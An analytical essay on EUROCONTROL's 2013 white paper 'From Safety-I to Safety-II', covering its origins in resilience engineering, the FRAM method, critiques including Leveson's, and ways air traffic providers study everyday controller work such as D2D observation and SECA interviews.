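# From Safety-I to Safety-II: the 2013 EUROCONTROL white paper and its use in European air traffic management

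## Where the white paper came from and the terms it uses

EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* is a white paper about safety in air traffic management (ATM), the services that keep aircraft apart and traffic flowing. It was published in September 2013 and is about thirty pages long. Its four authors wrote for people who manage safety in air traffic organisations, and asked them to study how everyday work goes right as well as why it sometimes goes wrong. They used "Safety-I" for the aim of having as few things as possible go wrong, and "Safety-II" for the aim of having as many things as possible go right. The paper is free, and anyone who credits EUROCONTROL may copy it for non-commercial use. EUROCONTROL published it "for information purposes", and it has no legal force.

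### EUROCONTROL, the service providers and the authors

EUROCONTROL is an intergovernmental civil-military organisation that supports aviation across Europe. *What Next* (Licu, 2013), a set of slides for a meeting in Munich, put its membership at 40 states. In July 2011 the European Commission nominated it as Network Manager, the body that looks after European air traffic as a single network. *Network Manager View on dealing with Operational Safety from a ‘Systems’ Perspective* (Sultana, 2015) listed the Network Manager's functions: designing the route network, managing traffic flow, and coordinating scarce radio frequencies and transponder codes (the codes radar systems use to tell aircraft apart). The white paper came out of the Network Manager's safety unit.

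Air navigation service providers (ANSPs) do most of the controlling. These organisations run air traffic control in a country or region, such as DFS in Germany and NATS in the UK. Their controllers work in airport towers and in control centres, where each team looks after a block of airspace called a sector.

By 2013 most ANSPs had a safety management system (SMS), meaning formal arrangements for finding, assessing and controlling risks, and a department to run it. Much of that department's work began with a report that something had gone wrong, such as two aircraft passing too close or a vehicle straying onto a runway. Investigators looked for the causes and proposed remedies, and analysts tracked whether the number of such events fell. The department also assessed risks before the organisation changed its equipment or procedures. Macchi (2010), in *A Resilience Engineering approach for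 the evaluation of performance variability*, cites EUROCONTROL's 2001 definition of that task as establishing safety requirements and demonstrating that the system meets them.

The five main operational risks in EUROCONTROL's *Network Manager Annual Report 2013* (2014) were likewise all ways for something to go wrong: flights with a missing or faulty transponder, landings without clearance, failure to detect an occupied runway, controllers' "blind spots", and conflicts with traffic in adjacent sectors. According to EUROCONTROL's *Safety Intelligence for ATM CEOs* (2013), air traffic management had caused no fatal accidents in European civil aviation in the previous decade. Safety departments therefore learned mostly from events that had caused no harm.

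Two of the white paper's authors came from outside EUROCONTROL. Erik Hollnagel was a professor at the University of Southern Denmark's Institute of Regional Health Research and chief consultant at a regional centre for healthcare quality. He had earlier worked on nuclear power, aviation and software engineering. Jörg Leonhardt was head of human factors in the safety management department of DFS, and led a joint DFS and EUROCONTROL project on "weak signals". The author page lists these two first, followed by the word "with" and the names of two EUROCONTROL staff. Tony Licu headed the Network Manager's safety unit and had a background in air traffic control operations and engineering. Steven Shorrock was project leader for safety development. He was an ergonomist and psychologist with a doctorate in human factors in air traffic control.

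### From resilience engineering to the white paper

The white paper's ideas grew out of resilience engineering, the study of how systems keep working through expected and unexpected conditions. Macchi traces the field to an October 2004 symposium of safety researchers and practitioners. Earlier changes in safety thinking had followed disasters such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, but Macchi attributes this one to a growing sense that the available tools could not predict accidents in complicated organisations. Cook (2015), a physician speaking at a EUROCONTROL event in Barcelona, traced the interest in ordinary work further back, to *A Tale of Two Stories*, a 1998 work about the "second stories" behind failures, which describe how people usually manage the conflicts and competing demands of their jobs.

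EUROCONTROL launched a project in January 2007 to find out what resilience engineering could offer ATM. Leonhardt, Hollnagel (then at MINES ParisTech) and Luigi Macchi, Hollnagel's doctoral student, formed the project team, and Barry Kirwan, who led EUROCONTROL's safety research, was their contact there. In September 2009 the project produced EUROCONTROL's *A White Paper on Resilience Engineering for ATM*. It already contains much of the 2013 paper's vocabulary, including "performance variability" and "intractable" systems, which are too complicated or changeable to describe in full, but it does not use the names Safety-I and Safety-II.

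The 2009 paper also introduced its readers to FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which is Hollnagel's way of modelling how work fits together. An analyst first lists the functions in a piece of work, that is, the activities it needs, such as monitoring traffic or issuing a clearance to a pilot. On paper each function is a hexagon, with a corner for each of six aspects:

- the input, which starts the function;
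- the output, which it produces;
- the preconditions, which must hold before it can start;
- the resources it uses;
- the time available or the order of events;
- the control, meaning the plans, procedures or expectations that steer it.

The output of one function can be the input, precondition or resource of another, which links the hexagons into a web. The analyst then considers how each output might vary, for instance by coming late or being imprecise. Variations that are harmless on their own can reinforce one another when they combine, which is the "functional resonance" in the method's name. Once the analyst has found where this could happen, the last step is to damp the harmful combinations and strengthen the useful ones.

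ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, explains the method with a coffee maker. If the filter is badly seated, it and the powder may collapse when the water goes in. People usually check the filter, and the coffee turns out fine. The 2009 paper used an overflight as its example, in which an aircraft crosses an area of airspace without landing there. Its model has ten functions, including planning, coordination and communication between sectors, and traces a single instruction to climb from one function to the next.

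FRAM was still immature. The 2009 paper placed the use of resilience engineering in ATM at the "feasibility stage", with a first full case study under way on a system that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low. Macchi carried out such a study for a landing approach at Stuttgart and compared the results with the official DFS safety assessment. He concluded that his version of FRAM could identify emergent risks, which arise from interactions rather than from the failure of one part. This evidence is encouraging, but Macchi had developed that version himself, under the supervision of FRAM's inventor.

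*FRAM & ATM*, a slide report on six workshops held over three years for staff from DFS and two other ANSPs, gives a less flattering picture. About fifteen human factors experts and controllers took part. They began with what they thought was the easiest case, an overflight from A to B, but got stuck after writing down 13 functions and struggling to name them. A second attempt went no better. Hollnagel gave them more theory and took them through the Linate accident, a runway collision at Milan in 2001.

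The group then worked on a real incident from the Frankfurt tower. It happened on a very windy afternoon, when two supervisors were away at a meeting and fourteen people were in a noisy room. A senior controller handed over a working position in order to issue flow restrictions. Some information about a departure got lost in the handover, and controllers cleared two aircraft for take-off on paths that then conflicted. While working back from this incident to an ordinary shift, the participants had what the slides call their "first contact with Safety I & Safety II".

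Even here FRAM did not obviously help. The group's model had 16 functions, which covered only a very small part of the daily work. The group kept checking the model against the existing investigation report, so it mostly reproduced the report's findings. The participants made progress when they set incidents aside. They settled on 19 functions for the overflight, and in the last workshop they interviewed one another about everyday situations such as a handover or a runway change. They found the interviews promising and noted that operational knowledge was essential.

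The white paper was nearly ready when users of FRAM met in Munich on 11–13 September 2013. Licu told them that it was due for a EUROCONTROL seminar in Dublin two weeks later. His hopes for the collaboration included "Prove that it works and is worth it" and, last on his list, a change in the culture of ATM, including among regulators. The Dublin programme, EUROCONTROL's *A Systems Perspective on People and Safety* (2013), lists Leonhardt and Licu as opening the seminar and Hollnagel as speaking on the second day under the title "From Safety I to Safety II". The questions Hollnagel set for participants to consider beforehand included whether their organisations found out what adjustments people make to get the work done, and whether they chose events to learn from by severity or by frequency.

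Hollnagel set out the same ideas for safety management in general in his 2014 book, *Safety-I and Safety-II: The Past and Future of Safety Management*. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite then wrote a healthcare version for hospitals, *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2015), and published it themselves. Its title is almost the same as the EUROCONTROL paper's, so the two are easy to mix up.

### The basic terms

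Safety-I is the condition in which as few accidents, incidents and near misses as possible occur. People pursue it by removing the causes of malfunctions and hazards, or by containing their effects. A control tower's safety team takes this approach when it counts runway incursions (an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway without permission), investigates them, and takes a falling count as a sign of improvement.

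Safety-II is the condition in which the number of successful outcomes is as high as possible. Hollnagel and his co-authors also define it in their glossary as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. On this view, the tower's safety team would want to know how controllers kept arrivals and departures apart on all the windy afternoons when nothing went wrong. Some people in aviation prefer the label "Learning From All Operations", according to ICAO.

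Work-as-imagined is work as rules describe it and as designers and managers suppose it happens. Work-as-done is what people actually do, in a particular place with the staff, equipment and traffic of the day. The Flight Safety Foundation connects these terms with two older ones, the "blunt end" of an organisation, where designers and managers sit away from the task, and the "sharp end", where pilots and technicians work. As an example of work-as-imagined in air traffic control, *FRAM & ATM* uses the official arrival and departure charts for Düsseldorf. It compares them with the tracks that aircraft flew around the airport on 22 April 2013, which show what controllers and pilots did.

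Performance variability means the differences in how people do the same task as they adjust to conditions. The term is neutral and includes adjustments that go well, such as one that gets an aircraft safely through a storm. The 2009 white paper lists many reasons for variability, including tiredness and other bodily factors, ingenuity, colleagues' expectations, the organisation's demands, heat, noise and weather. For example, if a pilot asks for a higher flight level in a quiet hour, the controller may coordinate with the next sector and approve the climb at once. When the sector is full, the same controller may tell the pilot to wait, or offer another level that needs less coordination.

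The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off is the choice between spending time and effort on preparing and checking work and spending them on getting the work done. For example, a controller handing over a busy position can give a full briefing and stay beside the incoming controller for a few minutes. This makes it less likely that something gets lost, but it delays the outgoing controller's next job. Organisations make the trade-off too. Hollnagel and his co-authors attribute the habits of safety management partly to it, since counting the few events that go wrong is far simpler than counting the many that go right.

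## How the argument runs, and whether it holds

### From causes to everyday work

Hollnagel and colleagues start with the way safety specialists usually explain accidents. They call it the "causality credo", the belief that accidents happen because something went wrong and that investigators can find and treat the causes. The explanations have grown more elaborate since 1931, when Heinrich pictured an accident as a row of falling dominoes. In the later "Swiss cheese" model, active failures combine with weaknesses that were already present. But with either model, an analyst still works backwards from the harm to its causes.

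This works only if the system is decomposable, meaning that people can understand it by examining its parts. Technicians take this approach when they trace a dead radar screen to a faulty circuit board. According to the white paper, safety specialists wrongly do the same with organisations, dividing them into departments and roles, and with events, dividing them into steps on a timeline.

The method also depends on bimodality, the assumption that each piece either works or has failed. Hollnagel and colleagues accept this for a circuit board but not for people. A tired controller may work more slowly, take fewer aircraft or ask a colleague for help, but does not stop working entirely. In their glossary, they describe human performance as "sometimes better and sometimes worse but never failing completely".

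*From Safety-I to Safety-II* dates Safety-I to roughly 1965 to 1985, when air traffic control had few computers and people could generally follow what was going on. It then seemed reasonable to assume that procedures were complete, that operators did what they were trained to do, and that designers had foreseen every contingency. The paper concedes that these assumptions "probably never were completely correct", but argues that they have since become untenable.

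The white paper's main evidence of change is the growth in air traffic. In 15 EU states, aerodrome traffic rose from about 4.9 million movements in 1978 to 6.4 million in 1993 and 13.3 million in 2008. Over the same period, automation spread and support systems came to depend on one another. SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, had set goals of three times the capacity, ten times the safety, half the cost and 10% less environmental impact. A change that serves one of these goals affects the others in ways that are hard to predict.

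Hollnagel and colleagues conclude from this that ATM has become intractable, because it changes before anyone can finish describing it. The traffic figures support only part of that conclusion. They show that controllers handle far more aircraft, but a busy system can still be well understood, and an ANSP can absorb some growth by opening more sectors of a familiar kind. Better evidence would be a record of how often controllers met situations their procedures did not cover, or how often a change in one place had unexpected effects elsewhere, but the white paper has no such record.

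The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that designers who try to replace the operator with automation leave that operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In the white paper, Hollnagel and colleagues extend her point to anyone who writes a procedure or lays out a workplace. The author of a procedure covers the situations that come to mind, and controllers deal with the rest. The extension is fair, but it shows only that prescription is incomplete. The white paper makes the stronger claim that nobody can prescribe work in any detail except in "the most trivial situations". Yet standard radio phrases and minimum distances between aircraft prescribe much of what controllers do in situations that are far from trivial.

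If procedures leave gaps, people have to fill them. Suppose a controller usually skips a confirming call to the next sector because both teams can see the flight on their screens. On most days this saves time and does no harm. One afternoon the neighbouring controller has just changed a plan but not yet updated the screen, and skipping the call leads to a conflict, even though neither person did anything unusual and no equipment failed.

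The white paper calls such outcomes emergent. It contrasts them with a car crash on an unmade road in heavy rain, with worn tyres and a sleepy driver, where an investigator could go back and check each contributing cause. With an emergent outcome, the conditions that mattered may have lasted a few seconds and left no trace. Investigators then have to reconstruct them from what they know about ordinary work.

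That leads to the practical conclusion. Something that went wrong today has probably gone right many times before, so an investigator should first find out how it usually goes right. And since small adjustments happen on every shift, a safety department should choose what to study by how often it happens, not only by how serious it is. Hollnagel and colleagues sum up the contrast in a table, given here in shortened form:

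| | Safety-I | Safety-II |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Reactive: respond to events and unacceptable risks | Proactive: keep trying to anticipate events |
| People | Mostly a liability or hazard | A source of flexibility and resilience |
| Investigation | Find the failures that caused the accident | Learn how things usually go right, then explain the exception |
| Risk assessment | Identify causes and contributory factors | Find conditions in which variability becomes hard to monitor or control |

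### Counting what goes right

Hollnagel and colleagues also claim that Safety-II would make improvements in safety easier to demonstrate. Under Safety-I, perfect safety leaves nothing to count, so a manager cannot show that money spent on safety did any good. Under Safety-II, they argue, the manager can count successes, which are plentiful, and more of them mean more safety.

Their own figures for 2012 show otherwise. Airlines worldwide made 37.5 million flights and had 75 accidents, fifteen of them fatal. That is one accident for every 500,000 flights, so 99.9998% of flights had none. Halving the number of accidents would have raised that share to 99.9999%. Boards would be far more likely to notice the drop in accidents than the change in the fourth decimal place.

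The raw number of successes is even less useful. Halving the accidents would have added fewer than 40 successful flights, while a 5% rise in traffic at the same accident rate would have added about 1.9 million.

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* has a better-founded criticism of Safety-I than it has a remedy. It asks how anyone could measure SESAR's tenfold improvement in safety by counting how many fewer things go wrong. This is possible for accidents worldwide, which would fall from 75 a year to seven or eight. But European air traffic management had already gone a decade without causing a fatal accident, so its count of zero could not fall any further. Measuring the success rate instead would not help, since it would be 100% before and after.

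A safety department needs a measure that varies among shifts that all ended well. One candidate is how early controllers act when two aircraft are on course to come too close. Suppose the typical figure in one sector rises from four minutes to six after a change to the display. There was no accident before or after, but the department has a difference it can examine. It would have to compare periods with similar traffic and weather, and check that sectors with longer margins also have fewer close encounters. It would also have to watch for controllers who turn aircraft needlessly early to improve the figure. The white paper does not offer such a graded measure.

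The white paper shows a bell curve three times to illustrate its argument about where people should look. Accidents are in the left tail, everyday work is in the middle and exceptionally good performance is in the right tail. The percentages on the curve (19.1%, 15.0%, 9.2% and so on) are the standard areas under a normal distribution and do not come from aviation. The horizontal axis does not name anything measurable, so the curve does not show measured performance, though it can give that impression. The far left slice is 0.1%, which on 37.5 million flights would mean 37,500 accidents, 500 times the real number. Shorrock (2019) used an adapted version with "<0.0001%" for accidents in commercial aviation in *What makes your ANSP safe?*, a talk to chief executives in Copenhagen.

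The white paper labels events in the middle of the curve "easy to manage" on the grounds that their origins are uncomplicated, yet its case for Safety-II depends on everyday work being too complicated to describe. Both can be true if each adjustment is simple and only the combinations are hard to follow. But then a department that studies adjustments one at a time will miss the combinations, to which the white paper attributes accidents.

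### Complementary views or a paradigm shift

Hollnagel and colleagues assure safety managers that Safety-I and Safety-II are "complementary". They say that many existing practices can stay, perhaps with a different emphasis, and that familiar methods are good enough for most adverse events. Elsewhere they are much more critical of those methods, writing that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work" and that the world "cannot be explained by cause-effect models". In the epilogue, they suggest that people may need "something akin to a paradigm shift".

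These statements cannot all be true as written. If cause-effect models explain nothing, a department has no reason to keep using them for most of its cases. Minimum distances between aircraft constrain normal work, and so does the rule that pilots read clearances back to the controller. Air traffic control would be much more dangerous without them.

The trouble comes from the white paper's inference that people cannot prevent failure by eliminating variability, because success and failure both depend on it. This is a good reason not to eliminate all variability, but it does not justify tolerating a particular adjustment that does more harm than good, such as clearing an aircraft onto a runway without looking to see whether it is free. The white paper's conclusion has a milder version, in which organisations manage variability "rather than just constraining it". This version is the one a safety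 manager can use, and it leaves room for rules and existing methods.

Shorrock answered some misreadings in *What Safety-II Isn't*, an article for the website Safety Differently. He denied that Safety-II was "just theory" or meant the end of Safety-I, and repeated that the two views were complementary. But he also called it "no less than a paradigm shift", so the tension remains. The tension eases if the shift is in what people pay attention to, rather than in which methods they may use. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2022) criticises the evidence for Safety-II and regards the two philosophies as "diametrically opposed" and hard to reconcile.

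*Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, contrasts safety management through centralised control with safety management through guided adaptability. This avoids much of the problem of contrasting two definitions of safety. An organisation can plausibly use more control in some places and more adaptability in others, but it is harder to see how it could hold two definitions of safety at once.

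### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson rejected the whole contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II in *Safety III* (2020). She is a safety engineer at MIT and had co-edited a 2006 book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and David Woods. The white paper lists her accident model, STAMP, among those that follow the causality credo. She was criticizing Hollnagel's books, not the white paper, but many of the passages she attacks closely resemble passages in it.

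Leveson's main charge is that Safety-I is a straw man. She writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that designers could foresee and prevent everything. Engineers begin with the losses they want to avoid. They identify the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to those losses, and try to design them out or control them. They do this before any accident, so she thinks "reactive" is the wrong word. The white paper's own table supports her, because it classes responding to an unacceptable risk as reactive, even though the harm has not happened yet.

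The strength of the charge depends on whom Safety-I is meant to describe. As an account of safety engineering it is a caricature, and the white paper names nobody who thought that designers had foreseen every contingency. It is more accurate for an ANSP's safety department, where much of the work did begin with an incident report and end with a count, although staff also assessed changes in advance. Writing about hospitals in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, Lawton (2018) argued that the original philosophy of Safety-I was systems thinking, and that people should not dismiss it because managers have sometimes practised it badly.

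Leveson also objects that "goes right" has no fixed meaning. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while poisoning its surroundings, so more things can go right without fewer going wrong. Similarly, if a sector in a control centre takes 46 aircraft an hour instead of 40 and all of them get through, successes have risen, but the controllers have less time to deal with a surprise. From Safety-I to Safety-II presents Safety-II as resolving the conflict between safety and productivity, but counting both as things that go right doesn't remove the conflict. Even a measure of how early controllers act makes sense only once someone has decided what they must avoid, which is a hazard in Leveson's sense.

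Leveson and the white paper disagree less about emergence than they appear to. Leveson agrees that some accidents arise from interactions rather than from a broken part, but insists that they still have causes. For example, when an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw, its computers treated it as still airborne and blocked reverse thrust. An investigator has to look at how the parts interacted, but can then explain the accident without difficulty. The white paper's main text also allows for explanations, though "of a different nature", while its glossary suggests that explaining such events through known processes may be impossible. Leveson's version is clearer, and Safety-II could adopt it without losing anything.

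Leveson is more critical of the white paper's argument about intractability. She argues that if the engineers who designed a system cannot understand it, an operator has little chance of coping when it does something unexpected. A defender of the white paper could rightly reply that controllers do not need a full description of European air traffic to keep two aircraft apart in their own sector. But in Leveson's account, people can rescue a situation only if they can see that a hazard has arisen, have accurate information in time, and have some means of acting on it. All three depend on the design of the system as well as on the people in it.

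*Safe by design?* (2020), a blog post written during an MIT workshop on STAMP, traces the dispute to a disagreement about adaptation. Leveson thinks that if a system relies on people to adapt, its designers have not finished their work. Resilience engineers think people will always have to adapt, because complex systems are messy. Hollnagel and colleagues credit the safe flights of 2012 to pilots, controllers and engineers who adjusted their work, while Leveson credits aviation's record to decades of safety engineering. Accidents would be very rare if either explanation were right, so the accident figures cannot be used to choose between them. To do that, someone would have to watch ordinary shifts and note how often controllers had to depart from the plan to keep traffic safe.

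Later contributions have complicated the dispute more than they have resolved it. *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel*, a response from the Danish Society for Patient Safety, points out that Leveson draws on models and methods from the Second World War. She openly acknowledges this and says she chose the label "Safety-III" only to match Hollnagel's. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, finds that the literature on all three approaches gives risk only limited treatment. This is a particular problem for Safety-II, because an uneventful shift does not show what could have happened. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, in *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, are more favourable and credit Hollnagel with giving patient safety an alternative to linear models of error and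 compliance.

Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, restated her case for healthcare and warned at more length against learning from success. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with a design flaw, hundreds of times before a patient received a massive overdose. Anyone studying the earlier treatments might have concluded that the machine was safe. She also cites Jens Rasmussen, who suggested that people seeking efficiency drift towards the limits of safe behaviour. She thinks they usually discover those limits only by crossing them.

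Yet one of Leveson's cases supports the claim that the same behaviour can lead to both success and failure. A nurse had never given a certain drug before operations, and patients had come to no harm. Then the hospital introduced a similar type of surgery that required the drug. Nobody told the nurse, the doctor's usual handoff did not include the drug, and the electronic record did not show who should give it. According to Leveson, investigators using her methods worked this out after the third such event.

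*Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare*, a 2026 article, recommends that reviewers ask how a process usually succeeds as well as how it failed on the day. In this case, they would have learned from the first question that the nurse was working as normal. But someone watching the earlier operations would have seen only that nobody gave the drug and nobody needed it. To see the danger in advance, that observer would also have needed to do a hazard analysis, asking what the new surgery required and how it could go wrong.

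## How to study everyday work in a control centre

An observer who knows the hazards still has to decide which work to watch and what to write down. The white paper's guidance on this is in a one-page closing note from EUROCONTROL, which lists approaches that many providers already have, including observation, safety culture surveys, storytelling and team resource management (training in making the best use of colleagues, information and equipment). Hollnagel and colleagues offer no special toolkit, and EUROCONTROL warns that the listed approaches "are not 'Safety-II methods'". A safety specialist can use the same visit to the operations room to look for lapses or to find out how the team copes.

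### Choosing what to look at

In issue 31 of EUROCONTROL's magazine HindSight, *Learning from Everyday Work* (2020), Hollnagel gave fuller reasons than the white paper for choosing which events to study by how often they happen. He argued that people learn when they have plenty of opportunities, the situations are similar, and they can check afterwards that behaviour has changed. Handovers between controllers fit these conditions well because they happen on every shift, and a safety team can see within days whether people have adopted a new way of briefing. Serious accidents are rare, differ from one another and seldom recur in a form that would show whether people had learned from them.

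Frequency narrows the choice only a little, though, because so much control room work is frequent. It helps to have another reason to study a task, such as a recent change. Foster, Plant and Stanton warn in *A very temporary operating instruction* that even simple changes to air traffic control procedures can have unpredicted effects.

Another way to start is to study a difficult day that ended well, as Peters (2013) did in *Proactive Safety* at the Dublin seminar. Peters worked for DFS, and his slides begin with its 146 incidents in 2,993,866 instrument flights during 2012, or about one in 20,500. They then describe 20 June 2013, when thunderstorms moved across the region around Düsseldorf airport and pilots asked for headings to avoid them. Under the title "Why did it go right?", Peters credits controllers with anticipating bottlenecks, combining weather and traffic information, and opening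 and closing sectors as needed. He also lists non-standard radio phrases and working "outside the boundary for a limited time only".

The last two items show the weakness of studying one good day. Controllers may have done the same things on a stormy afternoon that ended in an incident, but the slides don't include such an afternoon for comparison. A safety team would learn more by recording the same details for five or six storms, some with incident reports and some without.

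Peters gives a more ordinary example that fits the advice about frequency better. Each sector is supposed to receive the right number of flight progress strips, the slips that carry a flight's details, but controllers got a great deal of irrelevant data and threw it out as soon as they could. Nobody reports this sort of nuisance, and a department can count the discarded strips in an afternoon.

### Watching people work

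One of the two observation methods named in the white paper's note is the day-to-day safety survey, or D2D, at NATS. In the presentation *D2D Safety Surveys*, Williams (2012), a NATS human factors specialist, sums up its rule as "Observing - NOT assessing". Observers record how often controllers use good techniques, but they don't record anything negative. NATS staff chose the techniques by reviewing five years of incidents and asking what would have helped. The techniques are visual scanning, active listening, defensive controlling, good strip management, and writing a clearance down while speaking it and reading it while the pilot repeats it. According to *D2D Observation Method*, a handout for observers, the surveys are meant to reinforce these habits and give faster feedback.

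D2D therefore gives a safety department a figure that can differ between shifts even when they all ended well. But an observer with a fixed list of good habits is unlikely to notice a workaround that isn't on the list.

The other method is EUROSS, used at the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany. The note does not explain what EUROSS observers record. A later study at Maastricht by outside researchers had a more open design than D2D. Callari, McDonald and Kirwan (2019), in *Investigating and operationalising the mindful organising construct*, interviewed nine controllers and four safety managers for about an hour each. Halfway through the interviews, they sat in on three shifts for 45 minutes at a time and noted how pairs of controllers dealt with each other, the supervisor and their equipment. The interviewees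 all checked their own transcripts.

A provider could copy this design but also recruit newcomers, who may notice oddities that their colleagues have stopped seeing. At Maastricht, managers helped recruit the participants, and every controller among them had at least ten years' experience there.

At the Spanish provider ENAIRE, observers watch controllers at work for around 50 hours in a week and ask them about what they saw. Rodriguez de la Flor, a controller who also works in ENAIRE's safety division, traces the programme to a tower where occurrences stayed unusually high despite better investigations. Within half an hour, the observers had spotted a problem with how controllers scanned the runway, which was behind many of the past incidents. Controllers commonly use a paper strip to remind themselves that a runway is occupied. The layout of this tower's working position made that reminder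 useless, so safety depended entirely on the controller looking at the runway.

ENAIRE traced the problem to initial training and wrote a new module in which controllers observed themselves. Occurrences fell by 80% the following year. The module could plausibly explain the fall, but ENAIRE had picked this tower because its occurrence rate was unusually high, and such rates tend to fall back without any intervention. Rodriguez de la Flor gives neither the number of occurrences nor a comparison with other towers. ENAIRE also judged the result by counting things that went wrong, which is a Safety-I method.

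### Asking controllers about their work

A questionnaire reaches more people than an observer can. In 2019, the Swiss provider skyguide used one to learn where and why its controllers departed from procedures, though it left out regional aerodromes and military units. In one part, controllers classified fictitious situations as a violation, a "grey zone" or normal operations. In other parts, they gave their own examples and said what made compliance difficult.

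Hulliger and Reimann, who ran the study, found that deviations were comparatively frequent in voice communication, areas of responsibility, noise abatement and traffic priorities. Controllers found it hardest to comply in bad weather, in heavy or complex traffic, and when they had to apply a procedure they rarely used. Some thought certain procedures were senseless or contradicted one another.

Only about 22% of staff replied, so the results cannot show how common deviation was across skyguide. Respondents also judged deviations in other people's areas to be more harmful to safety than those in their own. A survey like this is useful for locating troublesome procedures but is a poor way to find out whether ignoring them is safe, which the respondents themselves were unsure about.

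DFS prefers to hold workshops. Gontar and Kurth, who work in its safety department, write that an ordinary auditor asks whether a process is in place and whether people follow it, and the answer to both is usually yes. In a "local safety survey", controllers discuss their daily routines and where the rules do not fit, and the survey team also listens to supervisors and managers. The team files every issue by category in a database, so it can see when a tower and a control centre have the same problem. It then returns to each unit to ask whether the problems are still there. Gontar and Kurth report "many small improvements and several large ones" over five years, but do not describe any of them.

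### Weak signals and SECA

People may be more open in a private conversation than in front of colleagues. In its Weak Signals project, EUROCONTROL developed a method for private interviews. According to SKYbrary's *Weak Signals Approach to ANSP Safety Performance* (2024), the project began at the end of 2011 as a collaboration with DFS, universities and research institutes. It defined a weak signal as a piece of information that looks like background noise until someone connects it with other pieces and sees a pattern. The project team recognised the danger that people who search for patterns tend to find the ones they expect.

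The interview method is called Structured Exploration of Complex Adaptations (SECA). EUROCONTROL's March 2022 white paper *Unearthing Weak Signals for safer and more efficient socio-technical systems* describes it in full. The interviewer asks a controller to describe something from everyday work that stood out but did not call for a report. It may be an awkward moment, a case no procedure covered, or a routine that feels pointless. The conversation then moves through four dimensions. The table shows how this might go for an example from the paper, in which a controller on a quiet night accepts an aircraft on a direct route, a shortcut between points on its planned path. The notes in the right-hand column are invented.

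| Dimension | What the interviewer asks | Possible notes on the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What happened, and why did it stand out? | Little traffic. A flight close to its destination came over on a direct route. |
| Responses | What did you do? What do the written rules require? What would most of the unit, a newcomer or an experienced colleague do? | Accepted it at once. The rules give the receiving sector time to set conditions. Most colleagues accept; a newcomer might call first. |
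| Pressures | Did managers, colleagues or anyone outside the unit expect something of you? | The pilot wanted the shortcut. At night the unit expects controllers to accept all of them. |
| Conflicts | Which goals did you have to balance, and how did you decide? | A shorter flight against time for the next sector to prepare. Light traffic settled it. |

The question about newcomers is useful because it lets people describe a risk without admitting that they take it. EUROCONTROL recommends that controllers do the interviewing, since interviewees find it easier to talk to someone who shares their experience. Analysts trained in qualitative research then label each passage with a short code, such as "pressure from pilots", and compare the codes across interviews. They stop collecting interviews when new ones add nothing.

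Six interviewers from two European ANSPs tried the method for about 15 months. Each interview took 1 to 1.5 hours, including the write-up, so three a month would take an interviewer about four hours. The interviewers were unsure at first how to run the conversations. They later concluded that SECA works best with many interviews from similar sectors. The SECA paper does not state how many they carried out. It reports that staff at one unit talked more about traffic and staff at another more about training, but with a small sample, this difference may partly reflect who was asking.

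The best finding was about direct routes that controllers did not log. They were supposed to enter each one in a daily log, but in some units the computer system did not recognise all the routes. One interviewee was sitting beside a colleague when the system did not recognise a route, and suggested writing an entry so that someone would add it. The colleague refused because it was not obligatory, and the interviewee eventually made the entry.

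No incident investigator would have found this, because there was no incident. A manager could find out how many routes are missing, whether logging one takes too long, and whether other units have the same gap. EUROCONTROL proposes a short survey next, to ask controllers whether they have ever dealt with a missing route and whether it is common. This is a sensible guard against finding only what one expects, since the pattern may be just one person's bad night. Analysts would then look for other places where missing information adds to controllers' workload. The SECA paper does not report that either provider ran the survey or corrected the system.

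Schmitz, Lombardi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Operational Safety by Leveraging the Structured Exploration of Complex Adaptation Framework*, applied SECA to 50 interviews with controllers. They had large language models suggest the codes and group them into categories. Human analysts then reviewed the results and judged about 90% satisfactory without changes. Reviewing the models' suggestions is an easier test than coding the interviews independently and comparing the two sets of codes.

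The paper gives one example of a weak signal. When bad weather coincides with complex traffic, controllers come under pressure from management and have to rely on their own experience. This agrees with what skyguide's controllers wrote, but anyone who has worked in a control room would probably know it already. The unlogged routes were a more useful finding because somebody could fix them. Faster coding helps a department analyse more interviews, but a broad category such as "organisational pressure" can hide the detail that made a story worth collecting.

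### How such work goes wrong

Observation is most likely to fail by turning into compliance checking. This could happen even with D2D, although its observers look only for good techniques. When a good technique appears less often than it should at NATS, human factors specialists work with safety managers and operational staff to decide on improvements, according to AEROSPACE's *Human factors in air traffic management*. That is reasonable, but if a manager starts comparing teams by their scores, controllers will perform the listed techniques whenever an observer is in the room. Answers to an open question such as "What made that difficult?" are harder to turn into a score.

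Fear of blame does similar damage. In a comment printed with the skyguide study, the company's chief operating officer thanked controllers for their openness. He also wrote that he wanted to learn the reason for any deviation so that he could "act accordingly", and he listed personal comfort and lack of knowledge among the possible reasons. This might not encourage a nervous controller to say more. Gontar and Kurth say that controllers must be able to trust that nobody will use what they say against them. A department should decide before the first interview who will see the notes and what it will do if someone describes a serious breach. It should also keep observers out of decisions about a controller's licence or promotion.

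Controllers will also stop talking if nobody acts on what they say. DFS staff supported the local safety surveys partly because they saw some of the problems they had raised solved quickly. Investigators at LFV, the Swedish provider, have discussed recommendations that are never implemented in workshops about their own work. Woltjer, Lundberg and Josefsson, who developed the workshops, write that this can happen because the people receiving the recommendations lack money or staff, or never agreed on what the investigation was for. The results of an interview programme could easily go unused too. Each finding needs a named owner and a date by which the people who raised it will hear back, even if the answer is no.

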